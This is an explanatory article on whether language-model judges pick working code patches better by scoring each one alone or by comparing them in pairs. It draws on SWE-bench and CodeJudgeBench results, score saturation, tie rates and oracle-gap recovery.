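# Comparative versus absolute grading when language models judge code contributions

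## What does it mean to grade a code contribution alone or against another?

A patch is a set of edits to a code base that fixes a bug or adds a feature. A contributor submits a patch as a pull request, and a maintainer, someone with authority over the project, merges or refuses it. Language models now write patches too, so a developer can generate eight attempts at one bug and then have to sort them. Another language model, called a judge, can do the sorting. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of language model judges in software engineering up to August 2025, five of which dealt with patches.

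In single-item scoring, also called pointwise or absolute grading, a judge receives one patch and returns a score or a verdict. In pairwise comparison, it receives two patches and returns the better one, or a tie. He and colleagues also list a "list-wise" format, in which the judge ranks more than two candidates at once. People who use a judge may want to know which candidate is better or whether any candidate is good enough, and a comparison answers only the first question.

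### One bug report and two fixes

A user of Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, reported that Python could not save a figure to a file if the figure's legend was draggable with the mouse. The report briefly mentioned that draggable annotations, the text labels on a chart, caused the same error. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight patches for this report. One patch edits the class that handles dragging for both legends and annotations, and removes the reference to the on-screen canvas before saving. Another edits only the legend class, switching dragging off before saving and on again after loading. The legend-only patch seems a sensible fix for the main complaint, but it doesn't fix the error for annotations.

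To determine which patch works, researchers run hidden tests afterwards that neither the patch's author nor the judge can see. Here the shared-class patch resolved the issue and the legend-only patch did not. When the judge scored each patch alone, it ranked the legend-only patch first and the shared-class patch sixth of the seven that contained any edits. When it compared patches in pairs, the shared-class patch came first. Singh and colleagues also report a case with the opposite result, so this example illustrates how the formats work but does not show which is more reliable.

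### What the judge receives and returns

In every format, the judge reads the bug report and the patch, usually without running any code. For a score from 1 to 10, Singh and colleagues instruct the judge to trace the code by hand through some test cases, write out its reasoning, and then rate correctness. A 10 means correct and robust, a 5 means borderline, and a 1 means incorrect. The judge scores each patch in a separate call, without seeing the others.

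A critic is a judge that returns a yes/no verdict on one patch. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tell their critic to answer yes only if the patched code would pass the failing test that the issue describes and would break no test that passed before. The critic also gives a one-sentence reason and a confidence from 1 to 5. They call the critic several times on each patch and count the yes votes, which produces a coarse score. With five votes, the score ranges from zero to five.

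Their pairwise judge, which they call a comparator, must fill in a longer form before deciding. It must guess the fault from the issue text, list what each patch changes, state whether each change would plausibly repair the fault, and note any effect on unrelated behaviour. If only one patch fits the guess, that patch wins. If both fit, the one with fewer side effects wins. The comparator declares a tie when the two patches do the same thing or when neither fits, so tied patches may both work or both be broken.

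The fourth format is a hybrid in which Singh and colleagues show the judge both patches and have it score each from 1 to 10. The higher score wins, and equal scores tie. They call this pairwise, as many papers do, although the judge uses the same scale as in single-item scoring. Here, however, it can see both patches when it chooses each score. When Singh and colleagues combine the results of many pairs, they keep only the winner and the margin, so 9 against 8 counts the same as 3 against 2, and any information in the scores about absolute quality is lost.

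The table sets the four formats side by side, with invented outputs for the Matplotlib patches.

| Format | One call contains | Possible output: shared-class patch, legend-only patch | Accurate output if both patches were broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Report and one patch | 9; 8 (two separate calls) | Two low scores |
| Yes/no (critic) | Report and one patch | Yes; no (two separate calls) | No; no |
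| A/B/tie | Report and both patches | A | Tie |
| Two scores side by side | Report and both patches | 9 and 4 | Two low scores |

### Where the two formats come from

Paired comparison is much older than language models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a way to measure things for which no ruler exists, such as the seriousness of a crime: ask people which of two is greater, treat each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden value, and work out the distances between items from how often one beats another. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave the idea a form that is still in common use. Each item has a positive strength, and if A has strength a and B has strength b, then

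P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If patches A and B have strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times in four, and the same is true if their strengths are 300 and 100. Multiplying every strength by the same number doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine the overall level, however many are made. They can show that one patch is three times as strong as another, but not whether either patch works.

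Singh and colleagues use this property to argue against single-item scoring. They reason that because comparisons fix no common scale, a score given in isolation has no scale to refer to, and judges overrate plausible but wrong solutions. But the property only limits what one can recover from comparisons. A judge can still measure a patch against an outside standard, such as whether the code would pass the tests. How well judges apply such a standard is an empirical question, and in experiments many candidates do share the top score.

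The names of the two formats for language model judges come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). They wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings of chatbots and used GPT-4 to grade answers to 80 two-part questions. In "pairwise comparison", GPT-4 chose answer A, answer B or a tie. In "single answer grading", it gave one answer a score from 1 to 10. A further variant supplied a reference solution. They noted that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight patches, for example, need eight single scores but form 28 pairs. They also noted that single scores may miss small differences and may shift when someone replaces the judge model. Cost mattered a lot at the time, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) listed chatbots by their single-answer grades.

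### Three uses of a verdict

The first use is choosing from a candidate pool, the set of patches a system has generated for one task. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Lo and Liu, 2025) treats patch selection as one of five phases in automated bug fixing, alongside preparing the repository, locating the fault, writing the repair and validating it. A system that has to submit something only needs to identify the best candidate, but if it may decline to submit, it also needs a standard that the best candidate must meet.

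Ranking whole systems, as a leaderboard does, also requires only their order. Either format can provide it, by averaging each system's scores over many tasks or by counting how often its answers beat those of other systems.

Deciding whether to merge a pull request requires a fixed standard. A maintainer with only one pull request has nothing to compare it with, and a maintainer with two may be right to reject both. Comparing two patches can provide that standard only if the maintainer already knows how good one of them is.

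### How SWE-bench supplies an answer key

To check whether a judge is right, researchers need patches of known quality. Most work on patches takes them from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from real project history. They collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the 11,407 merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. They then ran each project's tests before and after the merged edits, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also dropped tasks that would not install or run, or whose tests call functions that first appear in the merged patch, since a solver could not guess those names. This left 2,294 tasks.

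Each task splits the original pull request into hidden tests, taken from the edits to test files, and a reference solution, taken from the remaining edits. The model receives the issue text, without any comments posted after work on the human fix began, and the code as it stood before that fix. To grade the model's patch, a script restores the old code, adds the hidden tests, applies the patch and runs the tests. The patch must pass every "fail-to-pass" test, which checks that the bug is fixed, and every "pass-to-pass" test, which checks that existing behaviour still works. A missing result counts as a failure. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

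Two smaller versions appear in most of the experiments on judges. SWE-bench Lite has 300 tasks from 11 of the 12 projects, including the Matplotlib example. Jimenez and colleagues chose these tasks to be more self-contained and to focus on bug fixes. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes it as a human-validated subset. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, 93 software developers took part in the validation, and three of them reviewed each task for a clear description and suitable tests. Epoch AI nonetheless estimates that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

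Running the tests is a form of single-item grading, since each patch is checked alone against a fixed standard and either passes or fails. The results rank two patches when one passes and the other fails, but not when both pass, even if a maintainer would strongly prefer one. Passing the tests is also only a proxy for being worth merging.

### What "discriminates better" can mean

The most direct measure is accuracy on pairs of one right and one wrong patch. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 such pairs, drawn from programming-contest problems rather than real projects. For its code-writing and code-repair tasks, a right answer passes every unit test and a wrong one fails at least one. The benchmark allows no ties in pairwise judging and presents each pair twice, once in each order, so a judge with no skill scores 50%.

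Where a judge may declare ties, accuracy needs a companion figure, the tie rate: the share of right/wrong pairs on which the judge does not decide. Sunkaraneni and colleagues fold the two into one number, the comparator edge:

comparator edge = (1 − tie rate) × (accuracy when the judge decides − ½)

A judge's edge is the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half when each tie earns half a point. A judge that decides every pair and is right 60% of the time has an edge of 0.10. A judge that decides only one pair in five but is right on 90% of those has an edge of 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. The second judge separates right from wrong slightly less well overall, even though it is far more accurate on the pairs it decides. On one pool of patches, Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured a similarly small edge of 0.04, which rose to 0.09 when they gave the judge access to the project's code.

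The same measure works for single-item scoring. Each patch in the pair gets its own score, the higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie. Zheng and colleagues did this for chatbot answers and found a gap between the two formats only when they included ties. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and its single scores each matched human votes 85% of the time with ties excluded. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% for pairwise verdicts and 60% for single scores.

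Pair-level measures still leave a step to the final choice, because a pool of eight patches may contain one that works, or seven, or none. The resolve rate covers the whole process: it is the share of tasks on which the chosen patch passes the hidden tests. Its upper limit is the oracle rate, the share of tasks on which at least one patch in the pool passes. Since both depend on how good the pool is, a fair contest between two formats has to use the same pool. Oracle-gap recovery corrects for the pool by asking how much of the possible gain a selection method achieves:

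oracle-gap recovery = (selected − single) / (oracle − single)

Here "selected" is the resolve rate after selection, "single" is the rate for one patch without selection, and "oracle" is the oracle rate. Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One attempt per task resolved 67.0%. With eight attempts per task, the oracle rate was 79.0%. Their selector, which filters patches with critics and then compares the remaining patches in pairs, reached 76.4%. Recovery was therefore (76.4 − 67.0) / (79.0 − 67.0) = 9.4 / 12.0, or 78.3%. Selection resolved 47 more tasks than a single attempt did, out of a possible 60.

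Recovery depends somewhat on the baseline. The 67.0% comes from a separate single run, whereas the eight attempts in the pool averaged 68.4%. Starting from that average, recovery is 8.0 / 10.6, or about 75%. Recovery can fall below zero when a judge picks wrong patches so often that choosing at random would do better.

A high recovery does not mean that the chosen patches are fit to merge. The selector missed 118 of the 500 tasks. On 13 of them, the pool held a working patch that the selector did not choose. On the other 105, no patch in the pool worked, but the selector still submitted one because it is designed to fall back on the patch with the most critic support when none clears the filter. The formula excludes those 105 tasks because no choice among the eight patches could have resolved them, but a maintainer would have had to reject every patch submitted for them.

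## Why do single-item scores bunch at the top of the scale?

A judge that scores candidates one at a time may give most of them the same top score, so the scores can't be used to rank them. This is called score saturation. Singh and colleagues give an example from a programming contest. The task was to match each group with the first element in a list that divides the group's size. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, wrote 16 programs for the problem and then scored each from 1 to 10. Only four programs were correct. Twelve received 10/10, and nine of those were wrong.

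Three of the twelve top-scoring programs were correct, and the fourth correct program scored 3. A random pick among the top scorers would therefore have had a one in four chance of being correct, the same as a random pick among all 16. The selection rule took the first of the tied programs, a nested loop that works on small examples but exceeds the time limit on large inputs.

Ties can lead to a wrong choice only when some of the tied programs are wrong. In another of Singh and colleagues' cases, 15 of 16 programs scored 10/10 and 14 of those were correct. The rule chose the incorrect one, which had an off-by-one error, because it came first in the list. In a third case, all 16 programs scored 10/10 although only one was correct, and the rule chose that one because it happened to come first. Singh and colleagues selected these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often saturation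 occurs.

### How wrong code gets full marks

A judge that reads code without running it mostly looks for faults. If it finds none, it has little reason to give less than the top score, so a ten-point scale can work much like a two-point one. A faulty program ties with a sound one at the top whenever the judge misses the fault, even if it would have noticed the difference when shown both programs together.

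Faults are easy to miss in code that looks right. *DevBench* (2026), a benchmark for code-writing models, compared scores from Gemini 2.5 Flash with human scores on 450 pieces of code. The scores differed by more than two points on 50 of them. Gemini scored 31 of those too high, most often (19 cases) because it missed a subtle logical error, such as a wrong variable, in code that was well formed and suited its surroundings. It scored the remaining 19 of the 50 too low, usually because it required fuller documentation than the human graders did.

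Better code-writing models may make this problem worse. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied three judges on patches for 250 SWE-bench issues, written by eight configurations of the coding agent OpenHands. The judges accepted a larger share of wrong patches from more capable configurations, with an average rank correlation of 0.94. The difference between their acceptance rates for right and wrong patches also shrank as capability rose. The result is observational, but one possible explanation is that stronger agents fail in subtler ways. If so, judges would have to improve to keep saturation from rising.

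Judges also accept code with obvious faults. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, examined programs from a damaged model that often added an extra closing bracket, which stopped Python from parsing them. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, acting as a yes/no judge with a reference solution for each program, accepted 61% of the programs that did not parse, compared with 83% of those that did. A stray bracket hardly changes how a program reads, which may be why the judge overlooked it. The judge model dates from 2024, and newer ones may be stricter.

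How lenient a judge is also depends on the task. Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured how often a critic accepted answers to arithmetic word problems from GSM-Plus and patches for SWE-bench. The small model Qwen3-1.7B accepted 96% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones on the arithmetic problems. The much larger Qwen3.6-27B accepted 94% of right patches and 96% of wrong ones, so its approval gave no evidence that a patch worked.

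### Is the lack of a common scale to blame?

Singh and colleagues argue that isolated scores lack a common scale, but this does not by itself explain the bunching. To choose a patch from a pool, a judge only needs to apply one standard consistently to the patches for that task. Suppose one judge scores four patches 2, 4, 5 and 9, and another scores them 6, 7, 8 and 10. The judges share no scale, yet they rank the patches identically. A judge could fail by drifting from one call to the next, or by scoring patches so close to the maximum that it can't separate them, but the lack of a common scale implies neither failure.

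Not all judges bunch their scores at the top of the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), four models scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The two Qwen3 judges' scores were heavily concentrated near 10, while the two GPT-OSS judges used a broad part of the range. All four scored solutions in isolation, so isolation alone can't explain why only two of them gave mostly top scores. The researchers also reworded the scoring prompt for the GPT-OSS judges and averaged 64 scores per solution. The new wording shifted the scores up or down but left the rankings almost unchanged, with rank correlations above 0.9.

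Single-item scores can also reflect small faults in code. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) planted defects in contest programs and had Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek judges score the results. One defect narrowed an integer type, so the program still compiled and failed only on numbers too large for 32 bits. All three judges lowered their scores on average, although Gemini's fell only about half as much as the others'. DeepSeek also gave programs lower scores after a rewrite that did not change their behavior.

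### Scores and comparisons on the same pairs

CodeJudgeBench allows a direct test, because the same judges graded the same pairs of programs in both formats. Jiang and colleagues started from 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and had strong models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write several programs for each. They dropped any problem for which every program passed or every program failed. From the remaining problems, they randomly drew right and wrong programs to form 2,103 code-writing pairs, each with one right and one wrong program.

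Another 2,409 pairs each contain a successful repair and a failed one, both written by a model that was given a failing program and its error message. The remaining 840 pairs each contain two test cases, only one of which states the correct output. Strong models wrote the programs, so many of the errors are subtle.

Ten judges scored the programs in the code-writing pairs one at a time, from 1 to 5. They gave both programs the same score on 37% to 60% of pairs, with an average of 49%. These figures count ties at any score, so they show that scores bunch together but not where on the scale.

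If only outright wins count, the ten judges average 35% by scoring and 71% by comparison. That contrast is unfair to scoring, because only the scoring format allows ties. The comparator edge is fairer because it gives each tie half a point.

For Qwen3-14B this is 45.5 + ½ × 46.9, or 68.9%, compared with 72.4% for comparative grading. The table gives the same calculation, in per cent, for all ten judges.

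| Judge | Right program scored higher | Wrong program scored higher | Tied | Scoring, ties at half credit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1 | 7.3 | 46.6 | 69.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5 | 7.6 | 46.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 41.8 | 12.4 | 45.8 | 64.7 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7 | 9.7 | 51.6 | 64.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5 | 11.4 | 49.2 | 64.1 | 74.9 |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus-14B | 38.2 | 16.8 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 69.4 |
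| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1 | 16.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23.8 | 15.7 | 60.4 | 54.1 | 64.2 |
| R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B | 32.5 | 30.8 | 36.7 | 50.9 | 71.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1 | 31.5 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 67.1 |

Giving half credit for ties reduces the average gap from 35 points to 11, but comparison is still more accurate for every judge. For the better scorers, ties could account for the remaining gap too. When Qwen3-14B gave two programs different scores, it ranked them correctly 86% of the time. If it made the same choices on those pairs when comparing, it would need to be right on only 57% of the tied pairs to reach its comparison accuracy.

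That can't be the whole explanation for the weaker scorers. Even if R1-0528-Distill-Qwen3-8B had been right on every tied pair, it would have reached only 69.2%, short of the 71.6% it achieved by comparison. It must have scored some pairs in the wrong order but judged them correctly side by side. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave the higher score to the wrong program more often than to the right one.

The ties show that these judges often can't determine whether a program is correct when they score it alone. Jiang and colleagues attribute the ties to the lack of a direct comparison. They add that graded scores are a poor fit because code is either correct or not, but a judge that could reliably recognise correct code would never tie a right program with a wrong one, even on a two-point scale. All ten judges are fairly small, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The gap may be different for stronger models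 such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was the most accurate judge when comparing programs directly but was not among the ten.

### Larger pools produce more ties

Scores have more chances to tie in a pool of eight answers than in a pair. To measure this, Sunkaraneni and colleagues had a small model write eight answers to each of 1,319 GSM-Plus problems. They then drew smaller pools from the same eight answers and averaged the results, so that only the pool size changed. The table shows, in per cent, how often answers tied for the critic's top score and how often each method chose a correct answer. Without any selection, a single answer was correct 49.1% of the time.

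| Pool size | Tie for critic's top score | Critic | Majority vote | Pairwise comparison | Oracle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.6 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 80.4 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 92.6 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 83.6 |

As the pool grew from two answers to eight, the critic's oracle-gap recovery fell from 54% to 40%, while pairwise comparison's stayed between 77% and 80%. With eight answers, the critic did worse than taking the most common final answer. This method suits arithmetic better than patches, because two working patches seldom have identical text.

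Ties rise partly because a larger pool has more candidates that can share the top mark. If a judge gave full marks to 60% of candidates at random, at least two would tie at the top in 36% of pairs, 82% of pools of four and 99% of pools of eight. A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without the pool size. The critic on GSM-Plus rejected most wrong answers and still left ties at the top, since a pool of eight often contains several right answers and a wrong one that also receives full marks.

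### How a good correlation can hide poor selection

People often check a judge by correlating its scores with a trusted measure of quality across many tasks. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows why this correlation can mislead. Landesberg took 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, and used four candidate answers for each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the reference ratings included in the data.

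The overall correlation was 0.47, which many teams would accept, but it was only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Using GPT-5's scores to choose one of the four answers achieved only 21% of the possible gain over a random choice. This method selected the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers than others. A judge can achieve a high correlation by recognising those prompts, even if it cannot distinguish between the four answers to any one prompt. The same could happen with patches. If a judge gave 9 to every patch for an easy issue and 3 to every patch for a hard one, its scores would correlate well with the test results but be useless for choosing between patches for the same issue.

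The overall correlation r divides into two parts:

r = √(B₁B₂) × r_between + √(W₁W₂) × r_within

B₁ and B₂ are the between-prompt shares of variation in the judge's scores and the reference ratings, respectively, and W₁ and W₂ are the within-prompt shares. In Landesberg's data, the between-prompt shares are 74% and 81%, which leaves 26% and 19% within prompts. The second part is then √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27, or about 0.06. So only about 0.06 of the 0.47 comes from telling apart answers to the same prompt, the part that helps with selection.

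Ties weaken that part further. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on its 0–100 scale, and it gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. On 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. Landesberg gives an example with four answers of quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge ties all four, the choice among them is random and the average quality is about 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

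Easy candidates can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to the candidates for each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and the share of the possible gain achieved by selection rose to 67%, but the judge was no better at separating the close answers. On 512 mathematics problems with answers that were either right or wrong, like patches graded by hidden tests, the overall and within-problem correlations were closer together, at 0.38 and 0.30, but selection still achieved only 30% of the possible gain.

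GPT-5 could often tell apart answers that it had scored the same. When Landesberg had it compare 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and accuracy, with ties counted as half correct, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. On the pairs where the scores had tied but the reference ratings differed, GPT-5 chose the higher-rated answer 78.5% of the time.

The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a smaller test that compared all six pairs among four answers. GPT-5 achieved 80% of the possible gain with single scores and 69% with comparisons, on 40 prompts. The weaker GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26% with single scores and 12% with comparisons, on 100 prompts.

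### Ways to get more from single scores

A finer scale may not reduce the bunching, since GPT-5 already had 101 values available and left most of them unused. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared a 9-point scale with a 99-point scale on pairs of chatbot answers. With the finer scale, GPT-4o's tie rate rose from 17% to 20%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 24% of pairs instead of 35%, but its accuracy stayed at about 72%.

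Rescaling the scores afterwards does not help either. Landesberg fitted five judges' scores to the reference ratings with an order-preserving curve. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but did not improve the choice between answers, because such a curve can't separate two equal scores. The result is also evidence against blaming the lack of a common scale, since selection did not improve even when the scores were closer to the reference scale.

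A more successful remedy is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes one. Usually only the most likely score appears. Suppose the model puts 90% on 9 and 10% on 8 for one patch, and 60% on 9 and 40% on 8 for another. Both patches would receive a 9, but their averages are 8.9 and 8.6. Wang and colleagues found that the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases, which covered both single-item and pairwise formats.

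On the reasoning questions in their data, with ties given half credit, averaging raised GPT-4o's single-item accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%. Over that whole data set, GPT-4o was still more accurate when it compared items (90.5%) than with averaged single-item scores (88.0%). Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate with averaged single-item scores than with any form of comparison.

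Averaging works best when the judge gives its score without reasoning first. Once a model has written out its reasoning, it tends to settle on one score, which leaves little spread to average. For GPT-4o, reasoning cut the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.04 of the scale. But judges of code seem to need to reason first. In Jiang and colleagues' comparisons, models that reason at length clearly outperformed the others. The evidence on how much reasoning to ask for is mixed, and *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that the effect of extra effort differs between model families. Averaging also requires access to the model's probabilities.

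Where those are unavailable, a judge can score each candidate several times. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%. Selection accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, while the number of calls per prompt rose from 4 to 20. Scoring again only when the top two answers were close gave 51.0% accuracy with 7.7 calls per prompt. Repeated scoring removed most of the ties but seldom turned a wrong choice into a right one, and it can't correct a fault that the judge misses every time.

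A better judge made a much larger difference. On a shared set of 500 prompts, single scores from Llama-3.3-70B achieved 19% of the possible gain, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 69% for GPT-5.2. The within-prompt correlation rose from 0.23 for Llama to 0.70 for GPT-5.2.

Training on comparisons can also teach a judge to use more of its scale when it later scores items one at a time. In *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored written reasoning against a list of criteria and gave the maximum to 573 of 600 samples. The researchers got better results from a scoring model trained on groups of solutions to the same problem, with each group containing a good solution and deliberately worsened versions of it. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains a small judge partly on pairs built from its own single-item examples. On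 the test set, this judge outperformed Gemini 3.6 Flash, the strongest untrained judge in the study, by 11.8 points.

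## Does pairwise comparison pick the working patch more often?

The most direct test has a judge choose from the same pool of patches twice, once by scores and once by comparisons, and runs the hidden tests on both choices. Singh and colleagues did this on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue using mini-SWE-agent, a small program that lets a model read files and run commands inside a project. The same model then judged the patches from only the issue text and the edits, without opening the rest of the project, running any code or seeing how the patches were produced.

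Patches chosen by pairwise comparison resolved 100 of the 300 issues (33.3%), and patches chosen by scoring resolved 85 (28.3%). Taking the first patch without judging it resolved 79 (26.3%).

Some of the faults found only by comparison were simple. One issue described a crash in Matplotlib when a chart contained empty text. Two patches added the same check above the faulty line, but one of them lacked the indentation that Python requires on the line beneath the check. That patch won under scoring, and the other won under comparison. In another case, an error message in the web framework Django gave the wrong format for durations. The patch with the best score only added a help text elsewhere, while the patch that won by comparison also corrected the message.

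### How certain is a lead of 15 tasks?

Both methods chose from the same patches, so only the issues where one method succeeded and the other failed bear on the difference between their resolve rates. If the rates had come from separate sets of issues, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points either way, which is more than the 5-point lead. Suppose comparison alone succeeded on 20 issues and scoring alone on 5. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only 0.4% of the time. If the numbers were 45 and 30, the lead would still be 15 issues, but the chance would be about 11%. The lead would pass the usual 5% test only if the methods had different outcomes on no more than about 50 issues. Singh and colleagues describe cases where only comparison succeeded and cases where only scoring did, but they give no totals, so the result favours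 comparison but is not conclusive.

The judge also read every patch at least twice as often when comparing as when scoring. Scoring took eight calls per issue, one for each patch. Under Singh and colleagues' pairing scheme, the judge compares every patch with at least two others, so eight patches need at least eight comparisons. On contest problems, they tried one, two and three comparisons per candidate, which would be 8, 16 or 24 comparisons for eight patches, but they do not say which number they used for SWE-bench Lite.

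Scoring also gave each patch only a single whole-number score, and ties went to the patch written first. In the five SWE-bench Lite cases that Singh and colleagues print in full, the score rankings mostly follow the order in which the model wrote the patches, as they would if many patches had tied. The shared-class patch for the draggable-legend bug may have ranked sixth only because it was written seventh. In three of the five cases, scoring chose the first patch, as a system without a judge would have. Such ties would explain why scoring resolved only six more tasks than no selection.

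A better scoring method might have narrowed the gap. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge agents' work on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The paper used the probabilities the model assigned to up to 20 possible scores. A finer scale, repeated scoring and separate scores for different criteria each helped to tell good work from bad.

### Contest programs

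Comparison had a more consistent lead on programming-contest problems, where the judge sees a complete program instead of a set of edits. Singh and colleagues had each model write 16 programs per problem and then judge its own work. On the 165 problems of CodeContests, switching from scoring to comparison raised the share solved from 66.1% to 73.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4% to 46.1% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On the 279 problems of LiveCodeBench v5, the gains were 8.6 and 4.3 points, respectively. Each gain amounts to between 11 and 24 problems, so luck could explain part of any one of them, but comparison did better in all four cases.

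Selection matters most when a pool contains both right and wrong programs. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench v6, 40.2% of GPT-OSS-20B's programs were correct, while the program chosen by pairwise comparison was correct 63.9% of the time. On the easy problems, 99.3% of programs were already correct, so selection could raise accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points.

Comparison again used more calls, up to 48 per problem against 16 for scoring. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which both methods had 64 calls in total, including the calls that wrote the programs. Comparison used 16 calls for writing and 48 for judging, while scoring used 32 for each. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, comparison solved 45% of problems on average across the code benchmarks, and scoring solved about 33%.

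This matches the number of calls, but it uses the extra calls to score more programs rather than to judge each one more closely. A pool of 32 is more likely than a pool of 16 to contain a working program, but it also contains more faulty ones that can receive a 10. The 12-point gap is wider than the same model's gaps of 4.3 and 6.7 points on two of these benchmarks with equal pools, which suggests that the extra programs improved scoring's results little. The natural alternative would be to score each of the 16 programs three times and average the scores, but Landesberg's results with repeated scoring suggest that this would close a small part of the gap at best.

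Running the code can make either grading format unnecessary. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had Qwen3.6-35B-A3B write five programs for each of 258 LiveCodeBench problems and then compare them. On average, 70.2% of the programs were correct, while the programs chosen by comparison were correct for 75.2% of the problems. Filtering the programs with the example tests published with each problem also gave 75.2%, without a judge. Bug reports rarely come with such tests, which is one reason developers want a judge for patches.

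### Four pools of real patches

Sunkaraneni and colleagues ran the largest test of pairwise selection on patches, using the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Four models each wrote eight patches per task. The team stored these patches before judging began, and every selection method chose from the same set.

For this test they used comparison alone, with no critics. The judge voted three times on each pair, and they picked the patch with the most wins. The table gives the results in per cent. "Most similar" means picking the patch whose text most resembles the other seven, which needs no judge.

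| Patch writer | Average patch | Most similar | Comparison | Oracle rate | Oracle-gap recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4 | 70.0 | 75.7 | 79.0 | 69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4 | 67.4 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 46 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 76.6 | 58 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 62.6 | 61.0 | 74.8 | 27 |

Pairwise comparison beat the average patch in all four pools, by 5 to 13 points. This is unlikely to be luck, because the averages and oracle rates imply that the score from choosing patches at random would have a standard deviation of less than 2 points in any of these pools.

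The Gemma pool is the exception to a clear pattern, because several rules that need no judge did better than comparison. Picking the shortest patch resolved 62.8% of tasks, the most similar patch 62.6%, the patch that touched the fewest files 62.2%, and the first patch 61.8%. These leads over comparison are 4 to 9 tasks each, small enough to be chance, but the results show no sign that the judge added anything beyond a crude rule.

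The first patch did 5.8 points better than the average of the eight attempts, although it should have done about as well as the average if the attempts were alike. The later attempts were probably worse for some reason, and if so, a rule that only avoided the worst patches would have gained a good deal. But crude rules are not safe substitutes for a judge. On the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B pool, choosing the shortest patch resolved only 29.4% of tasks, far below the average of 53.8%. Only the similarity rule beat the average in every pool.

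None of the four writers was among the strongest models of its time. In their survey of automated bug fixing, Jiang and colleagues report that systems built on Claude Fable 5 resolve 80.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Li's results on three judges suggest that stronger writers make subtler mistakes. If so, picking the working patch from among theirs may be harder than it was here.

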